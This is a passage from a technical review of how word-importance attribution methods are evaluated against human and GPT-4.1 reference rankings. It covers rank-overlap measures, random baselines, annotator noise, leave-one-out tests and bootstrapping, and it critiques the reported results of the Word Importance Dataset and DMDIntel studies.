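If the lists differ in length, Corsi and Urbano's method assumes that the shorter one would have kept matching at the rate seen so far. With *p* = 0.9, comparing the reference's top three words with Q's full ranking gives a score of 0.76, between the 0.63 for two short lists and the 0.86 for two complete ones.

### What random rankings score

Rho and tau average zero for random rankings, but the overlap measures do not. Dragnev, in *Average Rank-Biased Overlap between independent rankings*, notes that RBO results are hard to interpret without a reference value. The average for random lists is easy to work out when both lists come from the same *n* words. At depth *d*, two random lists share a proportion *d/n* of their words on average, which leads to these values:

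| Measure | Average for random rankings | On the six-word prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Top-*k* overlap | $k/n$ | 0.50 for *k* = 3 |
| Average overlap to depth *k* | $(k+1)/2n$ | 0.33 for *k* = 3 |
| Extrapolated RBO | $(1-p^k)/\big(n(1-p)\big)$ | 0.88 for *k* = 6, *p* = 0.95 |

Random RBO falls as texts get longer. With *p* = 0.95 and lists of 20 words, it is 0.32 if annotators choose from 40 words and 0.13 if they choose from 100. An RBO of 0.4 would be close to random in the first case and well above it in the second. Removing stop words from both lists raises random RBO because it lowers *n*.

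### Results on the Word Importance Dataset

Osuský and colleagues tried three measures on their dataset. Annotators could rank at most 10% of the words in a text, so about 90% share the last rank, which is *n* + 1 if an annotator ranks *n* words. Annotators were instructed to consider the unranked words similar in importance.

The researchers made a reference by averaging each word's rank over the three annotators, ordering the words by this average, and applying the 10% limit again. Averaging gives more influence to annotators who rank more words. Someone who ranks six words puts their first choice six ranks ahead of the unranked words, while someone who ranks one word puts it only one rank ahead.

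They first calculated the Pearson correlation between ranks over all the words in all the texts. They found this unsatisfactory because so many words share the last rank, and they were mainly interested in the top 10%. Their second measure ignores order and counts the proportion of texts in which two rankings share at least one, two or three top words. The third is average overlap, with a depth of 10% of the text.

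The researchers tested six versions of a new model, along with some existing methods. They trained the model to spot words that they had inserted into ordinary text, assuming that important words look less like insertions. The best version was trained on texts with one random word added for every four original words. TF-IDF is a simple formula that favours words frequent in one text and rare in the others. The NLI-based system, the closest of these to an attribution method, starts from a model that judges whether one sentence implies another, and learns to mask as many words as possible without changing that model's prediction.

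| Ranking | Pearson | At least one top word shared | At least two | At least three | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.256 | 54% | 13% | 1% | 0.061 |
| TF-IDF | 0.309 | 66% | 20% | 4% | 0.121 |
| NLI-based system | 0.374 | 90% | 56% | 22% | 0.150 |
| Best new model | 0.376 | 82% | 52% | 14% | 0.178 |
| Pairs of annotators | 0.563 | 91% | 73% | 45% | 0.346 |

The new model scores higher than the NLI-based system on average overlap, but lower on all three counts of shared words. Average overlap gives more weight to agreement near the top of the list, because a word that both rankings put first counts at every depth. The new model's matches were probably nearer the top.

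The new model's lead on average overlap is weak evidence that it is better. The other five versions scored between 0.125 and 0.143, all below the NLI-based system, and choosing the best of six on the same 50 texts makes a lucky result more likely. TF-IDF is also a weak baseline here, because the researchers calculated it from the 50 texts alone, where most nouns and verbs must look rare. It scored 0.126 on news, the highest of any automatic method there, but only 0.044 on poetry, below the random baseline of 0.062. Neither result is reliable, because each domain has only ten texts.

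Osuský and colleagues estimate that their models are about halfway to human performance on measures that consider order. The best model's average overlap is 0.178, which is 51% of the human score of 0.346. But a random ranking scores 0.061, close to what the formula for random lists predicts for texts of this length. Measured from that baseline, the model covers 41% of the distance to the human score. For Pearson's coefficient, the same adjustment lowers the percentage from 67% to 39%.

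### Why random rankings correlate with the reference

A random ranking should have a correlation near zero, yet the Pearson figure is 0.256, probably because the researchers pooled texts with different last ranks. A 50-word text has five ranked words and 45 tied at rank 6, while a 70-word text has seven ranked words and 63 tied at rank 8. Most words in each text therefore have the same last rank in both the random ranking and the reference. When the texts are pooled, higher ranks in one ranking tend to go with higher ranks in the other, even if the two rankings have no top words in common.

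With equal numbers of 50-word and 70-word texts, this effect alone would produce a correlation of about 0.37. The real texts average 57 words with a standard deviation of 7, and a rough calculation from those figures gives about 0.25, which would account for nearly all of the reported correlation. Osuský and colleagues don't discuss the cause, so this explanation is an inference.

Pooling caused a similar problem for squared error, where a method could do well by identifying which prompts contained important words. Here a ranking only needs to reflect the length of each text, which every ranking does automatically under the 10% limit. Averaging correlations calculated separately for each text would bring the correlation for a random ranking back to about zero.

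### Why the human figure is not an upper bound

Osuský and colleagues describe the average agreement between pairs of annotators as an upper bound. But they compared models with the average of all three annotators' ratings, and an average, like a majority vote, is usually easier to match than another person's ratings.

The autumn-poem prompt shows that a method can exceed such a bound. Tau-b is 0.87 for annotators 1 and 2, 0.83 for 1 and 3, and 0.69 for 2 and 3, an average of 0.79. Method P has a tau of 1 with the mean of their scores. P exceeds the average because the mean is easier to agree with than a single annotator, not because P judges importance better than a person does.

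On the real dataset, a model could therefore score above 0.346, and the best model may be further from the highest achievable score than the table suggests. A fairer test would compare each annotator with the average of the other two, and the model with those same averages.

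## What annotator disagreement does to the results

A reference made from people's ratings contains errors, so even a method that gave every word its true importance would not match it exactly. Random errors make every method look worse by about the same amount, and averaging over more annotators reduces them. Adding annotators does not remove the errors they share, which favour methods that make the same mistakes.

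### Random error and the noise floor

Suppose an annotator's rating is the word's true importance plus a random error with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². "True importance" here means the average rating that an unlimited number of similar annotators would give. If *m* annotators rate the word independently, the error *u* in their average has a variance of σ²/*m*. A method whose score differs from the true value by *e* differs from the reference by *e* − *u*, and the expected square of that difference is

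$$E[(e-u)^2] = e^2 - 2e\,E[u] + E[u^2] = e^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

because the average of *u* is zero. Averaging over all the words gives

$$\text{expected observed MSE} = \text{true MSE} + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

A perfect method would therefore have an RMSE of about σ/√*m*, which is the noise floor. The table shows how this noise affects three methods when σ is 0.15.

| True RMSE | Observed, 1 annotator | Observed, 3 annotators | Observed, 10 annotators |
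|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.087 | 0.047 |
| 0.10 | 0.180 | 0.132 | 0.111 |
| 0.12 | 0.192 | 0.148 | 0.129 |

Annotator disagreement doesn't change which method has the lower expected error, but it shrinks the gap in RMSE and makes the difference harder to detect. With three annotators, the gap between methods with RMSEs of 0.10 and 0.12 falls from 0.020 to 0.016. If the two methods' errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference in MSE reaches twice its standard error after about 130 words with a perfect reference, 280 with three annotators and 580 with one. Real studies need more words because words in the same prompt are not independent.

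On the autumn-poem prompt, the spread of the three annotators' ratings implies a σ of about 0.16 and a noise floor of 0.091. Method P has an error of 0.041 after min-max scaling, which is lower than the expected error of a perfect method. We can't conclude anything from six invented words, but in a large dataset an error well below the floor would suggest that someone had tuned the method on the same ratings.

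### The ceiling on correlation

Random error also lowers correlations. Reliability is the share of variance in a set of measured values that is not random error, and Charles Spearman's attenuation formula of 1904 uses it to relate the observed correlation to the true one:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

$R_x$ is the reliability of the attribution scores and $R_y$ is the reliability of the reference. If the method gives the same scores every time, $R_x$ is 1 and the highest expected correlation is $\sqrt{R_y}$.

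The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *m* annotators from the reliability $R_1$ of one:

$$R_m = \frac{m R_1}{1+(m-1)R_1}$$

| Annotators | Reliability | Ceiling | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

Under the same assumptions, the correlation between two annotators equals the reliability of a single annotator. Two annotators would therefore correlate at 0.50 with each other, while a perfect method would correlate at 0.87 with the average of three. Agreement between pairs of annotators is therefore not an upper bound for a method.

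Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of the true correlation. The estimate depends heavily on using the right reliability. For an observed correlation of 0.69 against three annotators, using the reliability of a single annotator would give 0.98 instead of 0.80. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, warns that the correction does not replace precise measurement, although it can help show whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two sets of values really are unrelated. The correction cannot change which method ranks highest, since every method's correlation has the same ceiling.

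### Ranks and capped lists

These formulas assume that an annotator's error on a word is unrelated to the word's true value and to the errors on other words. Neither assumption holds for ranks. An annotator's error can only move the most important word down and the least important word up, and moving one word up pushes another down.

Noise is also more likely to reverse the ranks of words with similar true values. With three annotators and a σ of 0.15, normally distributed errors would put two words in the wrong order 5% of the time if their true values differed by 0.2, 21% of the time for a difference of 0.1, and 34% for a difference of 0.05. A perfect method would therefore lose rank agreement mostly on words whose true values hardly differ.

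Spearman recommended ranks for noisy data, claiming that they greatly reduce "accidental error", since converting scores to ranks limits the influence of outliers. But Kitagawa, Nybom and Stuhler (2018), who quote this claim in *Measurement error and rank correlations*, worked out conditions under which measurement error still biases Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau towards zero. They also developed a separate correction that relies on the errors being small, and tested it on simulations and on Swedish incomes across generations, which have far fewer ties than a list of top words.

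The 10% limit in the Word Importance Dataset hides most of the disagreement about the unranked words. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula to the annotators' average Pearson correlation of 0.563 would give a reliability of 0.79 and a ceiling of 0.89. Neither figure is credible, because even random rankings correlate positively on this measure. Osuský and colleagues expect that more annotators would lower the variance and improve the averaged rankings. That is likely, but the Spearman-Brown formula cannot predict the size of the improvement.

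### Errors that annotators share

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides annotation error into three parts: error that comes from the item and affects every annotator, each annotator's stable tendencies, and momentary noise such as a lapse of attention. Averaging over more annotators reduces the momentary noise, and also the effect of individual tendencies if these differ from person to person, but it does not reduce the error that comes from the item.

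Annotators can share an error only if "true importance" means something other than the rating they would give on average. In caption research, for instance, one could measure a word's importance by dropping it from a transcript and testing how much readers misunderstand.

If *b* is the shared error on a word, the method's score differs from the reference by *e* − *b*. Squaring this and averaging over the words gives

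$$\text{observed MSE} = \text{mean}(e^2) + \text{mean}(b^2) - 2\,\text{mean}(e \cdot b)$$

plus σ²/*m* if there is random error as well. The last term in the formula is what can change the order of the methods. It lowers the observed error of any method whose mistakes go in the same direction as the annotators'.

Suppose annotators focus on the topic of the autumn-poem prompt and all underrate the format word "short" by 0.3, but rate the other five words correctly.

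| Method | True RMSE | Observed RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.122 |
| Also underrates "short" by 0.3, otherwise perfect | 0.122 | 0 |
| 0.1 too high on "short", 0.1 off on every other word | 0.100 | 0.187 |

The method that repeats the annotators' mistake gets a perfect score and beats two methods that are closer to the truth. Adding more annotators who make the same mistake would not change the scores in the table.

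A single annotator's random errors can have the same effect, because they do not cancel out over a small number of words. For the autumn-poem prompt, P has an error of 0.041 after min-max scaling and Q an error of 0.173 when the reference is the average of all three annotators. With annotator 2 as the only reference, the errors are 0.147 and 0.153. The next table shows why, treating the average as the truth and annotator 2's departures from it as *b*.

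| | P, rescaled | Q |
|---|---|---|
| mean(*e*²) | 0.0017 | 0.0300 |
| mean(*b*²) | 0.0233 | 0.0233 |
| −2 mean(*e*·*b*) | −0.0033 | −0.0300 |
| Observed MSE | 0.0217 | 0.0233 |
| Observed RMSE | 0.147 | 0.153 |

Annotator 2 and Q both rate "Write" higher and "short" lower than the average. This agreement cancels out all of Q's own error and leaves the two methods almost tied. Adding annotators would restore P's lead if annotator 2's ratings were due to chance, but not if most people shared annotator 2's view.

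### Estimating the noise in a real corpus

Kafle and Huenerfauth report a concordance of 0.89 between their two annotators, and the formula for concordance links this figure to the mean squared difference between them. If the annotators' scores have the same mean and the same standard deviation *s*, that difference is 2*s*²(1 − 0.89). If their errors are independent and equally large, it is also 2σ². Therefore

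$$\sigma = s\sqrt{1-0.89} \approx 0.33\,s$$

The results of the two neural networks put *s* between about 0.18 and 0.25. The table shows the estimates for both ends of this range, assuming that each test word has a score from only one annotator, as most words in the corpus do.

| | If *s* = 0.18 | If *s* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| σ, and so the noise floor | 0.060 | 0.083 |
| Continuous network: 0.120 reported, noise removed | 0.104 | 0.087 |
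| Band network: 0.154 reported, noise removed | 0.142 | 0.130 |

Random error in the ratings could therefore account for a quarter to a half of the continuous network's squared error. If so, the network's score without that error would be better than 0.120, but still some way from perfect.

This estimate assumes that σ is the same for every word. If half the words were fillers such as "um" that both annotators scored identically, σ for the other half would be 0.117 instead of 0.083. The concordance also doesn't measure errors that both annotators make. The networks learned from these annotators' scores, so they may have learned the shared errors too, in which case the table overstates their accuracy.

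### More annotators or more prompts

With a fixed budget, a researcher can collect several ratings for each word or spread single ratings over more prompts. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports the second option, reporting that studies with one rating for each of *n* documents ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings for each of *n*/2. For comparisons between two systems, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) instead found that more ratings per item gave lower p-values for the same total number of ratings, over a wide range of budgets.

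The difference may come from what the studies measured. In the comparison of methods with true errors of 0.10 and 0.12, 580 words with one rating each were enough, while three ratings per word required 280 words, or 840 ratings. Single ratings are more efficient in that comparison because random error adds the same amount to both methods' expected MSE and cancels out of the difference. One measure in the study that favoured more ratings was how often one system is closer than the other to the average human response. Random error does not cancel out of that measure. It turns some wins into losses, and adding items does not correct this.

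A study with only one rating per word cannot estimate its noise floor, so at least some words need two or more. Having the same person rate every prompt is also risky, because that person's tendencies would affect all the reference ratings.

### Putting annotators on the same scale

If annotators use the scale differently, a researcher can rescale each person's ratings before averaging them. For example, if one annotator gives every word half the score that another gives it, their ratings would match exactly after rescaling.

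Min-max scaling each annotator's ratings removes differences in how they use the scale, but they can still disagree about which words matter. The three annotators of the autumn-poem prompt all use the full range from 0 to 1, so scaling leaves their ratings unchanged, and they still disagree about "short". Scaling can also remove real differences. If one annotator received prompts with few important words, their low ratings would be correct, and stretching them to match everyone else's range would introduce an error. Scaling is therefore safest when all annotators rate the same prompts, or a large random share of them.

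### Leave-one-out baselines

A leave-one-out baseline compares each annotator with the average of the others, and the method with the same averages.

| Annotator left out | Annotator's RMSE | P, rescaled | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.061 | 0.046 | 0.184 |
| 2 | 0.229 | 0.096 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.237 | 0.079 | 0.134 |
| Average | 0.176 | 0.073 | 0.181 |

In every row, P is closer to the other two annotators than the missing annotator is. Q is about as close as a typical annotator, although it gets the order wrong in three places.

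A method can match the human baseline without being very accurate. With σ at 0.15 and three annotators, a person's expected RMSE against the average of the other two is 0.184, because it includes that person's own noise. A perfect method would have an expected RMSE of 0.106. A method that scores 0.184 has a true RMSE of 0.15, as large as a single annotator's random error.

Neuroscientists who compare models with brain data use the same idea to estimate a noise ceiling, the score a correct model would reach. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* correlates each person's data with the group average. This slightly overestimates the ceiling, because the average includes that person. Leaving that person out of the average gives a lower bound. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* adds that rejecting a model requires more data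 if its score is not significantly below the ceiling.

With squared error, the bounds apply to a method's error against individual annotators' ratings. On the autumn-poem prompt, no set of scores can have an RMSE below 0.129 against all three people's ratings, and the leave-one-out bound is 0.194. P's error of 0.135 lies between these bounds. Q's error of 0.216 is above both, which suggests that annotator noise does not explain all of it, though this comparison uses only six words.

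Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned leave-one-out comparison into a formal test of whether a language model can replace human annotators. The test would also work for attribution scores, with words as the items. For each item, it compares the model and the left-out annotator by their RMSE against the remaining annotators, and records whether the model did at least as well. A significance test then checks whether the model's success rate exceeds the annotator's rate minus an allowance for the higher cost of human work. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a correction for multiple tests. The test needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items.

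Calderon and colleagues also propose averaging the success rates, which gives 0.94 for P and 0.39 for Q on the autumn-poem prompt. Q does much worse here than in the table because the test counts how often a method is closer, not by how much. Q is moderately wrong on almost every word, whereas the annotators are exactly right about some words and very wrong about others. The test also assumes that items are independent, which words from the same prompt are not, so a researcher should probably calculate one result per prompt.

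In many datasets, different people rate different texts. *AltRA-Test* (2026) handles this by resampling items, drawing several human annotations for each, and replacing one of them with the model's. The model passes if agreement in the groups that include its annotations is not significantly worse than in the all-human groups by more than an allowed margin. About 100 items were often enough. But most of the Kafle and Huenerfauth corpus could not be used, because most of its items have only one human rating and so no second one to compare it with.

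### Intervals from resampling

Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data. To compare two attribution methods, a researcher draws prompts at random with replacement, draws annotators in the same way, averages their ratings and calculates the difference between the methods' errors. The researcher repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as an interval. If the interval includes zero, the researcher cannot tell from the data which method is closer to the annotators' ratings.

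Many studies resample only the prompts, which treats the human reference ratings as free of error. *LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for evaluating summaries, resamples the annotators for every item to measure how much the results depend on who did the rating. In simulations where one system really was better, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* found that resampling both items and responses gave lower p-values than averaging the responses and resampling only the items, which made the real difference easier to detect.

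In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), changing the bootstrap strategy lowered the p-value for one measure from 0.032 to 0.020 with the same budget of 1,000 ratings, and reduced the best number of ratings per item from 100 to 40. If the same annotators rated every prompt, it is better to draw them once per bootstrap repetition than separately for each prompt. Otherwise a lenient annotator's habits average out across prompts, and the confidence interval will be too narrow.

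Resampling annotators also adds noise, since the same person can appear two or three times in a sample. On the autumn-poem prompt, this noise would raise P's typical error from 0.041 to about 0.085. The difference between the methods' MSEs is not inflated this way, so the interval should be given for that difference.

The difference in MSE between two methods, measured against the average rating, equals the average of their differences measured against each annotator, because the squared reference values cancel out. On the autumn-poem prompt, Q's MSE is higher than P's by 0.022 for annotator 1, 0.002 for annotator 2 and 0.062 for annotator 3. P therefore has the lower MSE in every resample of these three annotators. This doesn't show that P would do better with a fourth annotator or on another prompt, because bootstrapping only reuses the ratings already collected.

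### One reference or several

So far, disagreement has counted as error. Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that it can instead reveal ambiguity in the text or the task, and in 2022 Plank used the term "human label variation" for differences between annotators who may all be right. Chew and colleagues allow for this in their framework by giving each annotator a personal true value, which is a shared interpretation plus that annotator's stable departure from it. Annotators can still make mistakes, but only by failing to express their own view.

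*Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) argues against combining annotators' answers in subjective tasks such as hate speech detection, because the combined labels can favour the majority and hide real uncertainty. It recommends keeping the individual answers or their distribution, and reporting results separately for items on which people agree and disagree. Separate reporting would be informative for Q, which misses the reference by 0.2 on both "short" and "autumn". Its score of 0.4 for "short" is within the annotators' range of 0.3 to 0.9, but its score of 0.8 for "autumn" is outside their range.

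Some evidence suggests that annotator disagreement is partly systematic. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies with three doctoral students, 165 crowdworkers and 13 language models. The texts that divided the students also tended to divide the crowdworkers and the models, which random slips would not explain. However, clearer coding rules raised agreement, so some of the disagreement came from the instructions rather than from lasting differences of opinion.

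Chew and colleagues examined a dataset in which four people judged how pairs of sentences relate and explained their answers. Two months later, the same people reviewed the answers without knowing who had written them. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items. This figure is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of annotations. But the odds that annotators rejected their own earlier answer were about a third lower on these items. People seem to have stood by their minority answers, which is hard to explain if those answers were mistakes.

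The same data also offer some support for a single reference. Differences between items accounted for far more of the variation in error than differences between annotators (variances of 0.55 and 0.09). Chew and colleagues consider a shared truth appropriate when disagreement comes mainly from the difficulty of the items, and individual truths appropriate when it comes mainly from stable differences between people. They expect most real tasks to involve a mixture of the two.

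Averaging the ratings into a single reference also reduces random error and suits methods that produce one number per word. For squared error, it doesn't change the difference between methods. A method's average MSE against the individual annotators equals its MSE against their mean plus the variance among annotators, which is the same for every method. P and Q have MSEs of 0.002 and 0.030 against the mean, and 0.018 and 0.047 against the individuals, so the order and the gap are unchanged apart from rounding. Keeping the ratings separate would still show that the two methods have almost the same MSE against annotator 2's ratings.

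The choice matters more when combining answers discards information, as a majority vote or a capped ranking does. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* instead uses the earth mover's distance to compare a system's responses with the full set of human ones. This is the smallest average distance that one set of values would have to move to match the other. A single attribution score can't match ratings that differ, so for "short", rated 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the lowest possible distance is 0.2. Scoring against the distribution makes most sense for a method that itself produces a distribution.

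### Attribution scores vary too

Methods that sample a model's responses can give different scores when rerun on the same prompt. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) explains how this affects Shapley values. The calculation adds the value of each subset of the prompt in some places and subtracts it in others. If the model produces a new response each time a subset is used, these values no longer cancel, and the scores may not add up to the total they are supposed to divide.

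Storing one response for each subset and reusing it solves this problem and cuts the model calls for a six-word prompt from 384 to 64. Naudot and colleagues warn that reusing responses can make the model look less random than it is, and a second run with new responses could still give different scores. Averaging several responses for each subset makes the scores more stable, but ten responses per subset would raise the 64 calls to 640, and the scores still might not add up exactly.

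Even a fixed response may not be enough if a small change in wording greatly changes how the method measures the output. In *MaxShapley* (2025), which attributes answers to their sources, a language model gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that people would consider equivalent, although its scores hardly varied when it judged the same answer repeatedly. Methods also differ in stability. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* reports that results varied noticeably between runs for a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling, and much less for Integrated Gradients.

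Small changes to the model can also change how words are ranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made ten slightly altered copies of a small language model to imitate separate training runs, and ranked the words of test sentences by each copy's attention to them. Rankings from different copies had an average Spearman correlation of 0.637, and "not" and "bad" changed order 40% of the time. The copies are different models, so a faithful method might correctly rank the words differently, but a single human reference could not match all ten rankings.

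If a method's scores vary between runs with variance τ², independently of the annotators' errors, the expected MSE of one run rises by τ². Averaging *k* runs reduces the increase to τ²/*k*. With a reference reliability of 0.75, a method reliability of 0.8 lowers the ceiling on correlation from 0.87 to 0.77. Researchers can reasonably correct for annotator noise, since it is a fault in the reference, but noise in the method also affects an auditor who runs it once. A study should therefore test single runs and report how much they vary, unless it recommends that users also average several runs.

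## When a language model writes the reference

Adding annotators reduces random error but costs more, so some researchers use a language model to produce the reference values instead. Calderon and colleagues say a model is fast and cheap, works at large scale, doesn't get tired and is less prone to misreading the guidelines. It can also rate every text in the same way, which a changing group of crowdworkers can't.

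Whether a model is good enough depends mainly on the task. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed their replacement test on nine of the datasets. *AltRA-Test* tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and they passed in 35.3% of the combinations, or 47.3% with the best of five prompting techniques for each.

Joshi and colleagues evaluated their attribution method, DMDIntel, against a reference written by GPT-4.1, which listed up to 20 words for each text. The texts came from the Amazon reviews, HateXplain and FakeEdit datasets; FakeEdit contains Reddit post titles labelled fake or not fake. GPT-4.1's lists rank words by their importance to the label, so they do not describe the models whose predictions DMDIntel explains.

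### What a small human check can establish

To check GPT-4.1's rankings, two annotators ranked 100 texts from each dataset. The table gives the rank-biased overlap (RBO).

| Texts | Between the two people | Between people and GPT-4.1 | Rise in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.64 | 0.60 | 7% |
| Positive reviews | 0.72 | 0.70 | 5% |
| Hateful posts | 0.62 | 0.54 | 14% |
| Fake posts | 0.61 | 0.60 | 2% |

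Two lists of eight words drawn at random from the same 25 would have an RBO of about 0.27, so these figures reflect more than chance agreement. GPT-4.1 agrees with people slightly less than people agree with each other, except on hateful posts, where the gap is larger.

The last column estimates how much disagreement (1 minus the average RBO) would rise if GPT-4.1 replaced one person in a group of three. The estimate assumes that a third person would have agreed with the other two as closely as they agree with each other. *AltRA-Test* allows a rise of 10% by default, so GPT-4.1 would fail on hateful posts. It might not pass on the others either, because the test also accounts for sampling error. Joshi and colleagues had only two annotators, so they could not have run this test or the one by Calderon and colleagues, which both need at least three.

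Joshi and colleagues attribute the lower figure for hateful posts to the subjectivity of hate speech. But their two annotators agreed about as well on hateful posts as on fake ones, so subjectivity doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 did worse. The model may use different criteria from the annotators for what makes a post hateful.

A sample of 100 texts also leaves small differences uncertain. If the RBO between two lists varied from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.2, each average would have a margin of error of about ±0.04. The check could detect a model that ranks words badly, but not one that is only slightly worse than a person.

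It also can't show whether people would rank the attribution methods in the same order as GPT-4.1 does. Joshi and colleagues could have tested this directly by scoring the methods against the two annotators' rankings of those texts. For HateXplain, they could also have used the existing human highlights, although these don't rank the words.

*AltRA-Test* formally tests whether a model preserves the judgments that annotators share, but a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of them. If the annotations record each annotator's group, researchers can run the test separately for each group.

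### How DMDIntel ranks words

As a language model reads a text, it computes a hidden state for each token, a list of numbers that represents the text up to that point. DMDIntel takes these from one layer of the model and subtracts the hidden state that the model produces for the instructions alone. It then fits a linear rule that predicts each hidden state from the one before:

$$h_{t+1} \approx \mathbf{A}h_t$$

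Dynamic mode decomposition, a technique from fluid mechanics, breaks **A** into patterns called modes. DMDIntel keeps the five strongest modes, $\phi_1$ to $\phi_5$, and scores a token by how far the hidden state moves along them when the model reads it:

$$s_t = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{|\langle h_t - h_{t-1}, \phi_i\rangle|}{\lVert\phi_i\rVert}$$

This formula does not use the model's answer. A token scores highly if it changes the hidden state in a direction that is prominent for that text, whether or not the change affects the predicted label. Joshi and colleagues expect a token's score to be related to its effect on the label because they first fine-tuned each model on the classification task.

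They compared DMDIntel with Integrated Gradients, with a gradient-based version of SHAP (a method built on Shapley values), and with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA scores tokens the same way as DMDIntel but uses the directions in which the hidden states vary most. They used three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and 1,000 texts per dataset.

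### Results against GPT-4.1's rankings

Recall is the share of GPT-4.1's listed words that appear among a method's top 20 for reviews or top 10 for posts. Each cell in the table gives the range over the three models.

| Texts and measure | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | PCA | DMDIntel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews, RBO | 0.24–0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24–0.25 | 0.25–0.26 |
| Positive reviews, RBO | 0.26–0.28 | 0.21–0.22 | 0.25–0.28 | 0.27–0.29 |
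| Hateful posts, RBO | 0.24–0.26 | 0.22–0.25 | 0.23–0.30 | 0.25–0.26 |
| Fake posts, RBO | 0.38–0.39 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.41–0.44 | 0.41–0.42 |
| Negative reviews, recall | 0.57–0.62 | 0.47–0.48 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.68–0.69 |
| Positive reviews, recall | 0.61–0.66 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.70–0.74 | 0.75–0.76 |
| Hateful posts, recall | 0.60–0.62 | 0.50–0.59 | 0.60–0.67 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Fake posts, recall | 0.60–0.61 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.74–0.76 |

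According to the abstract, DMDIntel outperforms the other methods "by far". Across 12 comparisons (three models on four kinds of text), it has the highest RBO in seven, each time by 0.01, and trails the best method by 0.01 to 0.04 in the other five. Its recall is more convincing, as it is the highest in ten comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.07, and ties in another.

Joshi and colleagues give no intervals for these results, and the only ± figures in the paper describe memory use. If the difference in RBO between two methods had a standard deviation of 0.1 across texts, the average difference over 500 texts would have a margin of error of about 0.009. A lead of 0.01 would barely exceed that, and because the scores are rounded, a reported lead of 0.01 could be anything from almost 0 to almost 0.02.

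Joshi and colleagues also tried four versions of DMDIntel and reported the best one for each setting, which gave it more chances than its competitors to score well. With Qwen on negative reviews, the best version had an RBO of 0.26 and the other three had 0.24, while PCA had 0.25. When they kept seven modes instead of five for reviews, PCA had a higher RBO than DMDIntel in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth.

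Some of the baseline recall figures are uncertain because they differ between the main results and the appendix. For Llama on negative reviews, SHAP has a recall of 0.47 in the main results and 0.33 in the appendix. For Mistral, also on negative reviews, Integrated Gradients has 0.62 in one and 0.67 in the other, and the higher figure would cut DMDIntel's lead over it from 0.06 to 0.01. DMDIntel's speed advantage is much clearer, since it took at most 1.65 seconds per text on average and Integrated Gradients took at least 5.7.

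### How much a random ranking would find

Choosing 20 words at random from a 40-word text recovers, on average, half of any reference list. Joshi and colleagues report no random baseline, but the lengths of the texts they sampled allow a rough estimate. A third of the reviews had 15 to 40 tokens, a third had 40 to 70 and a third had 70 to 100. The posts were split equally between the first two ranges. The next table assumes that lengths are spread evenly within each range. The column for half the words is probably more realistic, because the example lists in the paper contain no stop words.

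| Texts and cut-off | Random, from all words | Random, from half the words | DMDIntel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, top 20 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.68–0.76 |
| Reviews, top 10 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.43–0.49 |
| Hateful posts, top 10 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Fake posts, top 10 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.74–0.76 |

By this estimate, DMDIntel beats a random choice on posts, especially fake ones, but perhaps not on reviews.

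One of the paper's examples, a complaint about a noisy phone, also supports this. The methods' lists and the reference together contain 21 different words, probably all the words in the review apart from stop words. GPT-4.1 listed ten of them as the reference. DMDIntel listed 19 for each model, including eight of the ten reference words for Llama and all ten for Qwen. Choosing 19 of the 21 words at random would find nine on average. SHAP listed only 12 words for each model and found seven reference words for Llama and five for Qwen, where random choice would find 5.7 on average. Its recall is lower than DMDIntel's here because its lists are shorter, not because it chose worse words.

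The RBO figures are also hard to interpret because GPT-4.1's lists appear to be short. Dividing the average number of matched words by the recall gives about eight words per review. Under the paper's formula, a 20-word list that begins with those eight words in the right order scores only 0.67, because its other 12 words count as disagreement. The methods' scores of 0.20 to 0.29 on reviews therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.64 and 0.72 between people. A random order of 25 words would score about 0.27 against an eight-word reference, which is again close to DMDIntel's result.

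With persistence at 0.95, RBO mostly measures how many words match. For fake posts with Llama, the overlap between the complete lists contributes about 0.33 of DMDIntel's RBO of 0.42. The results therefore offer little support for the claim that DMDIntel preserves the order of importance.

### The masking test

Joshi and colleagues also tested the methods on the models themselves by replacing each method's highest-ranked tokens with blank space and measuring how far the model's accuracy fell. A larger fall suggests the model depended more on those tokens. They left SHAP and the fake posts out of this test.
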